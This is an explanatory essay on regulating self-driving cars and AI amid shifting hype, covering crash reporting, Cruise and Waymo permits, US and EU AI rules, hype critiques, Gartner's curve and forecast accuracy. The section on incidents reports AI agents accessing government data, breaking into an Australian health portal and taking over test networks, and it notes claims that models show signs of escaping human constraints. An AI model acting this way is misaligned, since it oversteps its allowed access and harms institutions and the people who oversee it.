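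NHTSA explained the changes in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Its staff often took several days to follow up on a one-day report, and companies usually contacted them directly about the worst crashes. NHTSA estimated that the changes would cut the companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It still expected reports of about 5,400 self-driving car crashes a year. When it asked for comments in 2026, most of the 14 responses supported keeping the order.

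Crash reports can't fully replace the safety plans the NTSB wanted. Reuters reported in 2019 that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. A regulator reading reports of those crashes might have concluded that other drivers were the problem.

### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023 California issued permits that allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

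The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time. But it had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under the federal order. NHTSA could not have fined Cruise for leaving something out of a voluntary report. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

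General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, and by November 2026 it was operating in about 15 metropolitan areas. On 5 November three of its cars entered a section of Route 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

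Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and no car had hit anything. It still stopped freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year.

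The DMV could act before anyone was hurt because Waymo needed its permits to operate, and it could restrict those permits without ending service on city streets. The federal order only required companies to report crashes, so it would not have revealed that cars were entering construction zones without hitting anything.

Waymo also issued several recalls in 2026. Recalling a self-driving car often means updating its software. After one of its cars drove into flood water on a Texas road in April, Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles. By 30 November it had issued two more recalls, both on the same day, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

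Waymo's overall record looks much better than these incidents suggest. Fortune reported in November that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The result depends on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison, but the federal order makes the company's crash reports public, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

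The figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets. It is weaker evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in late 2025. It also can't show whether the cars prevent deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about three would be normal over the distance the figure covers, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

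### The law that did not come

In 2017 Congress was under pressure to pass a law on self-driving cars because companies were promising them within a few years. Disappointment during the slump removed that pressure. House members introduced new versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021, but neither got a vote, and self-driving cars later came into use without such a law.

The original bill, however, failed in 2018 because senators disagreed about safety. Companies were still making large promises then, so low expectations were not the cause. The slump better explains why hardly anyone worked to settle those disagreements afterwards, when there were few self-driving cars and their numbers seemed unlikely to grow soon.

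The federal bills of 2017 might not have made the cars safer. The compulsory safety reports would have helped, but the limits on states' powers could have given Cruise and Waymo grounds to challenge California's decisions in court, and those decisions were among the strongest safety measures anyone took.

Politicians became interested again once robotaxis were common in several cities. A House subcommittee took up another SELF DRIVE Act in early 2026. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill to stop self-driving cars from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Congress often passes vehicle safety measures as part of a large highway bill, and the next one was due by 30 September. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that in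 mid-November campaigners were still petitioning House Democrats to abandon the bill.

The states have been writing their own rules, including for driverless trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that the trucks were meeting public wariness and even lawsuits.

NHTSA is loosening some requirements while the government prepares others. Its parent, the Department of Transportation, proposed letting highly automated cars omit brake pedals, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the requirement for steering wheels too. That same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on safety requirements for how self-driving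 cars behave on the road, a matter the 2016 and 2017 guidance had largely left to the companies.

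## AI from 2022 to 2026: fear, promise and fear again

Regulators could count the crashes of self-driving cars, but when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody knew what a dangerous failure of such a system would look like or how soon one might happen. ChatGPT ran on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It worked well enough that people took seriously the claim that companies might soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Governments wrote rules with this prospect in mind in 2023, dropped or delayed some of them in 2025, and began to reconsider in 2026.

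### 2023: open letters and new rules

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not agree. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned a Senate hearing about the dangers of AI, while the psychologist Gary Marcus told the same hearing that AGI was not close "despite all of the media hype". Two weeks later Altman and many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

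*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to judge such risks, reports that people were soon discussing these warnings in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. It also describes the main objection, from the editors of the journal Nature, that talk of a future doomsday got in the way of dealing with the harm AI was already doing.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and to share their safety test results. Biden's officials set this threshold higher than any known model had reached. The order also dealt with existing problems such as discrimination by algorithms.

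Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union were among those that signed a declaration about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models.

The European Commission had already proposed a law, the AI Act, in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by use, so a program that screened job applicants would count as "high-risk" and have to meet strict requirements. But the model behind ChatGPT had no single use, and the draft barely covered such models. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models late in the process. In November 2023 France and Germany, which each had a promising AI company, tried to replace the chapter's binding duties with codes of conduct. Marcus, in *Crisis point in AI?*, blamed their leaders and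 suspected regulatory capture, in which governments serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. The binding duties survived, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have to assess serious dangers and report serious incidents.

Expectations were probably the main reason for Biden's reporting rule and the Bletchley declaration, because no AI system had yet come close to causing a catastrophe. Evidence also played some part, since GPT-4 could do things that few people had expected so soon. The European chapter owed more to ordinary evidence, because millions of people were using a product that the draft law hardly covered. Rivalry between states nearly led lawmakers to drop the chapter.

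### 2025: a new government and a race with China

President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The change of government is the obvious explanation, since nobody had discovered that AI was safer than Biden thought, but Trump had not campaigned on AI. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) found that his most serious discussion of AI before the election was with the YouTuber Logan Paul in 2024. Trump worried then that a faked video could start a nuclear war, but concluded that AI was coming anyway and "we have to take the lead over China".

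That same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to train, which made China look closer to catching up than expected. In February the successor to the Bletchley summit took place in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

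The new names reflected the message ministers wanted to send, but they changed the work less than one might expect. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and in 2026 it produced some of the best public evidence of how quickly those abilities were growing.

By the summer of 2025 many people thought AI was a bubble. GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August, and Altman said that investors were overexcited. These doubts did not obviously change anyone's policy. The White House kept to its July plan to remove rules that it thought were holding AI back. In September California passed a safety law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Those requirements make sense even if AI companies are overvalued.

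### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) describes the two changes that matter most for AI.

One was a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following technical standards, which the Commission had left private standards organisations to write by the end of August 2025. The organisations missed that deadline. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but by the end of April 2026 they were set to be postponed to the end of 2027, and to 2028 for certain systems.

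The other change was to European data protection law, which forbids companies to process sensitive information, such as data about someone's health or religion, unless an exception applies. The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. Ruschemeier objected that a system for making deepfakes might benefit from it, while scientists using a simpler program in life-saving medical research would still need patients' consent.

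Ruschemeier blames hype for much of this, but grants that geopolitics, new political majorities and economic worries also played a part. In *European AI FOMO*, Bieker and Nolan connect the Commission's change of direction to security and competitiveness as well as to a "fear of missing out" on AI. The missing standards adequately explain some delay, since it's hard to prove that a product meets a standard that hasn't been written. But the exception for sensitive data had nothing to do with standards. Expectations about AI and the wish to keep up with America and China are probably a better explanation for it.

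The delay affected the rules on hiring, credit and other uses of AI that already affect people, even though the duties for general-purpose models, which are partly about catastrophes that may never happen, had applied since August 2025.

### Claude Mythos changes minds in Washington

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. White House officials began drafting an order on the security risks of advanced models.

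Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event because he did not like the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, cited a Politico report that Trump's former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, had phoned him to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in the race.

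Trump signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. Earlier drafts had asked companies to give the government 90 days with a new model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortened this to up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of how well they can attack computers. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

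Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". The order did not restore Biden's requirement that companies share information, as the news site NOTUS pointed out.

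The causes are unusually easy to separate in this case because the same president was in office in January 2025 and June 2026, and he was just as worried about China. The evidence had changed, since Mythos could do something dangerous that officials had previously only heard predictions about. The new evidence therefore seems to be why there was an order at all, while rivalry with China is probably why it was voluntary and allowed only 30 days.

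The order created a voluntary reporting scheme, like the ones that had worked badly for nanomaterials and self-driving cars. This one may work better because only a few companies build such models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The scheme uses a test to determine which models it covers. The test is a better trigger than Biden's count of computing operations because it measures what a model can do, but it is secret, so outsiders can't check how the agency uses it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could "weaponize" their discretion against a company they disliked, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

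### Incidents and new warnings

In September the technology news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

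Models also improved quickly. Mythos was the first to take over even a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute. Less than eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every run they completed. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem dating from 1859.

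People inside AI companies were worried again. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help pace the technology. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed limits or delays of their own.

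A less expected warning came from China in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance that said the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, the government's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation.

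The argument that American safety rules would give China the lead assumes that China will not adopt any such rules itself. The essay makes that assumption less safe than it seemed when Trump cancelled his signing ceremony. Still, the essay has no legal force, and China may keep racing regardless of what its journals publish.

### Who regulates AI in the United States?

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with a grander term, "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Technology leaders signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive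 order and industry accord*).

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the order made the name of an expected technology the official term for everything from research models to spam filters. This could have practical effects, because a legal definition can determine which systems a rule covers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft one.

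Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, though members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most discussed was a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would write some existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Like a sunset clause, the time limit would make Congress decide again once it knew more. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

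Most of the compulsory rules come from the states. New York followed California with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In May 2026 Illinois legislators added a requirement for third-party audits, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #170*.

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". But a president can't repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The dispute has moved partly to the courts, where Colorado's law became the test case, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer on the small news site Addicting Info.

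AI policy may change again now that Democrats have won the November 2026 midterms and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign, so voters may have changed AI policy while thinking mostly about other things, much as they did in 2024.

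### Deep hype

Some researchers think that claims about superintelligence themselves threaten democratic oversight. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes this argument most fully. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which attaches to a product and collapses if the product disappoints, from deep hype, which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time. Such a promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so investors can stay excited for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves names nuclear fusion as another example of deep hype.

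On this account, vagueness about AGI helps the people promoting it. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it would be used for or how it would make money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it for their own purposes as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. Fear also helps them, because a company head who warns of extinction sounds like a responsible guardian. If the public believes that AGI is inevitable and that only its builders understand it, ordinary regulation looks pointless and private companies make the decisions.

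Investors may also profit from high expectations of AI before they are met. According to an article for Tech Policy Press, venture capitalists invest early and gain when others raise their estimate of a company's value. They need high expectations to spread, and can sometimes sell before those expectations are tested.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found a similar pattern in essays that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men said they could not foretell the future, then described AGI as the natural next step in history, with their own kind of company in charge of it. Barkett worries that these companies don't answer to voters. Barkett examined only two texts, though, and acknowledges that reading them can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

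The European Commission is the critics' best example of a government persuaded by inflated expectations of AI. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as people had once thought. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, published two days before the Digital Omnibus, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) traced this claim to the heads of American technology companies. They had already joined more than 200 scientists and scholars in asking von der Leyen to withdraw such claims. They also found the same expectation in an official policy plan that looked forward to "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

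In 2026 the website Tech Policy Press ran *The Hype Studies Series*, which treats hype as a political tool. Ruschemeier's essay on the Omnibus is part of the series. Its most useful idea is "epistemic capture", in which regulators come to depend on companies for the knowledge they need to regulate them. Only a few firms can afford to build the largest models, and they produce more research on the models' consequences than universities can. The NRC was in a similar position when it relied on fusion developers for estimates of how much tritium their plants would hold.

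### What if the expectations were too low?

The obvious reply is that many of these expectations turned out to be too low. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in August 2025 and Shrishak and Birhane that November, before the results of 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as "not technically feasible" and sustained by speculation, greed and fear. That claim is much harder to defend now that AI has helped settle the Riemann hypothesis and can break into well-defended networks. An October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

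Von der Leyen's prediction has also held up better than the letter criticizing it. It may still have been hype when she made it, if her only evidence was what company leaders said. But a government that had followed the critics' advice and planned for slow progress would have been less prepared for Mythos.

Some of these promises can be checked, so the claim that nobody can check them is also too strong. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several with dates. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024, Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Such predictions can fail publicly, although the people who made them could dispute the result because the terms have no agreed definition.

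The political half of the argument still holds as AI improves. If companies are building something that could transform society, it matters more who controls them. Epistemic capture doesn't depend on exaggeration either, because a regulator who can't test a model without its developer's help has the same problem whether the model is better or worse than advertised.

The history since 2023 is a bigger problem for the idea that talk of superintelligence weakens regulation. In 2023, such talk came before stricter rules in Washington and Brussels. In 2025, it accompanied looser ones, and in September 2026 the White House adopted the word "superintelligence" while rejecting regulation. The same expectation has supported opposite policies, depending on who was in office and how worried they were about falling behind.

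Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something else. Lobbyists used versions of these arguments about reactors and chemicals long before anyone promised AGI. News reports can't show how common each argument is in private meetings, but the finding suggests that the critics may give too much weight to superintelligence and too little to ordinary lobbying.

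Criticism of AI can also narrow the policy choices. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and scholars who focus on present harms. They argue that fear of extinction leads to calls for centralised control and the push to accelerate leads to rejecting regulation, while some critical scholars come close to treating reform as futile. Three texts are a small sample, but the warning that a story can narrow the choices applies to every side of the dispute.

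### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Belsunces Gonçalves also repeats the common charge that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

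Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated various outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

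People were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophes, which they rated as less likely but about equally serious if they happened. Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it slightly raised that concern.

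One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, this drop fell just short of statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. A big distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though the study can't rule out a small one.

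The study also measured the effect of a single exposure, and participants presumably answered soon afterwards. Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, people filling in a survey can rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. Legislators have limited time, and an afternoon they spend on a hearing about extinction can't be used to address biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

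Testing whether the warnings of 2023 distracted legislators would mean comparing their hearings, bills and budgets before and after. The laws give mixed evidence. Biden's order covered both kinds of risk, and the EU added its chapter on general-purpose models without removing the rules on high-risk uses. Missing standards explain much of the later delay to those rules, which could otherwise look like distraction. With nanotechnology, the fear of grey goo seems to have helped people notice the more ordinary danger.

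Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public more involved in AI policy, so they had a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, the warnings of 2023 mainly affected a few hundred officials and politicians, and no survey of the public would have detected that.

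## Can inflated expectations be recognised at the time?

In 2025 many people thought AI was overhyped, and in 2026 it did things few of them had expected so soon. Regulators would avoid a lot of trouble if they could tell inflated claims from sound ones when people first make them. The best-known tool for this comes from Gartner, a technology consultancy.

### Gartner's curve

Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995. It is a graph with time along the bottom and a technology's visibility up the side. The line rises to a peak, drops sharply and then climbs more gently. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the phases roughly as follows:

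1. The technology trigger is a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that attracts publicity, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. (It has nothing to do with the triggers in safety rules.)
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups crowd in and the press is excited, but products are expensive and hard to use.
3. In the trough of disillusionment, early trials fail publicly, reporters lose interest, and many suppliers merge or close. The others keep improving their products.
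4. On the slope of enlightenment, users learn what the technology is good for. When this phase starts, often far fewer than 5 per cent of potential users have adopted it.
5. The plateau of productivity begins at about 30 per cent. The technology eventually becomes so ordinary that the hype disappears.

The internet fits this pattern well, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). In the 1990s futurologists predicted that everyone would soon do all their shopping online. The market crashed in 2000 and 135 big internet companies failed, but telecoms firms had already spent billions on the fibre-optic cables that today's internet runs on.

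Linden and Fenn told businesses not to buy a technology just because it was fashionable, or ignore it just because it had disappointed people. This advice is sensible whether or not the curve is accurate. But they also claimed that most technologies "inevitably" go through enthusiasm and disillusionment, because people react the same way to each new one.

Their list of exceptions weakens that claim. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as AI, go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly. "Ghosts" work but attract too few users, and others become extinct when a rival replaces them. The whole course can take from two years to two decades. Almost any history therefore fits the model, which makes it hard to prove wrong and of little use for forecasting.

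### How many technologies follow it?

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still suggested that other models of how technologies develop should include patterns in which expectations peak, collapse and recover, though not necessarily Gartner's curve.

Van Lente and colleagues compared three cases: internet phone calls, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and need less extreme cold than older superconductors. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels affected each other. For example, a failed trial might end hopes for one treatment but not for gene therapy as a whole. But three cases can't show how common each pattern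 is.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany examined every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle curve. The Economist extended this work in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back.

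Together, the two estimates imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough, and 20 of those recover while 30 do not. The other 50 follow different paths, such as spreading steadily or never attracting much interest. A regulator would therefore be wrong about six times in ten by assuming that a technology in the trough will recover, and about four times in ten by assuming that it won't.

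*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a contrary finding from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja, in which most of 151 emerging technologies did go through all five stages. The disagreement may come from how researchers classify the technologies. The critic David Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from Gartner's later charts, and that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been at the peak. Cloud computing (renting computer power over the internet) is also hard to classify. An expert interviewed for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* put it at the very top of the peak, while The Economist later used it as an example of a technology that had neither euphoria nor a bust.

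A regulator can use the curve to predict that intense publicity will probably fade and that some of the companies that apply for permits during a boom will close. But the regulator can't use it to predict when a slump will come, how long it will last or whether the technology will recover. The curve also measures visibility, which has no fixed relation to danger. For example, self-driving test cars were still crashing in 2021, when the technology was in a slump.

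### What the other measures miss

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle curve by consensus. Researchers who want a less subjective measure can count news stories, track investment, or compare forecasts with what happened.

Counting media articles is the easiest way to track expectations, but it measures attention rather than exaggeration. A count of articles about nanotechnology in 2003 would have mixed stories about grey goo with stories about sunscreen. Coverage also grows when a technology succeeds. And exaggeration may start in research papers and grant applications, which a newspaper count doesn't cover.

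Investment shows how much money people will risk on a belief, but it also depends on the general mood of the market. Fenn (2002), in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, found unusually many technologies in the trough and attributed this to a surge of them entering the market during the boom of the late 1990s. Investors can also pay far too much for a technology that works. After the British railway bubble of the 19th century burst, the companies used the money they had raised to build the lines. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the think tank CFG, similarly finds both inflated valuations and genuine breakthroughs in AI. Falling share prices are therefore weak evidence about what a technology can do, and even weaker evidence about what harm it can do.

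Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a more direct test of whether expectations were inflated, but regulators have to decide before the outcomes are known. The comparison also works only for forecasts with a date and a clear test of success. Even then, it measures only forecast error, which can occur without hype.

A better way to recognise hype at the time is to compare a claim with the evidence already available. The panel that reviewed gene therapy for the NIH in 1995 compared the public's belief in the treatment with the results of the trials, and didn't need to know how gene therapy would eventually turn out. Such comparisons take time and experts, and they work best on claims about the present. For claims about the future, reviewers can point to a step that nobody has yet managed, but they can't rule out that somebody will manage it next year.

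Deciding how much exaggeration is too much also takes judgement. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as exaggeration of the positive aspects of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a particular context. On this view, two people could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a statement is hype. A hopeful sentence that is harmless in a funding application might seriously mislead a patient choosing a treatment. So an official who calls something hype should say which claim is inflated, what evidence is missing and whom the claim could mislead.

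### Is hype more than exaggeration?

Some researchers think that measuring exaggeration overlooks what matters about hype. In February 2026, 21 of them, including Galanos and Belsunces Gonçalves, published *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, a position paper meant to launch a new field. They argue that hype is bound up with funding, legitimacy and power, and is not "mere exaggeration or distortion". In their view, it affects which futures people consider possible and worth paying for, and often narrows the alternatives. They want researchers to study hype with methods ranging from interviews and fieldwork to computation and art, and schools and universities to teach "hype literacy".

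In their 2026 book *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, contrast the unrestrained hype of the internet boom with today's hype, which they think has become "structured, calculable, and governable". Gartner's chart may be a good example. If buyers read that a technology is past its peak and decide to wait, its suppliers lose sales, and the chart has helped to cause the slump it predicts.

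This research suggests useful questions for a regulator, such as who gains from a promise and which alternatives lost their funding because of it. Those questions matter even if the promise is true. But under the broad definition, hype is not mainly exaggeration, so calling a claim hype doesn't help a regulator decide whether to believe it. For safety decisions, the narrower meaning, expectations that run well ahead of the evidence, is more useful.

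### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

AI is an unusually good test of who can recognise inflated expectations, because many people made numerical forecasts about it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

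Todd reports these results, among others:

| Subject of the forecast | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
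| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. In November, AI also helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. More than 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and their median forecast now looks about 28 years too late.

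These results suggest that trusting cautious outsiders is not a reliable way to correct for hype. The certainty trough is a reason to distrust confident company leaders, but in this case their predictions were closer than the sceptics'. The Economist had good reasons for doubt in 2024, because only 5.1 per cent of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, and AI had already been through two slumps. The magazine added that AI might still transform the world, but a regulator who relied on its general verdict would have prepared for the wrong developments over the next two years.

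Todd's scoring has limits too. The largest misses were on mathematics and computing tests, which have clear scores that AI companies work hard to raise. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had an interest in showing that this was not hype. He does report that his revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

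Eighteen months is also a short time, and the forecasts were not independent. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have guessed too low on many questions because of a single mistake. The results are strong evidence that people underestimated AI in this period, but they don't show that the same people will underestimate it in the next one, or that company leaders are usually right about new technologies.

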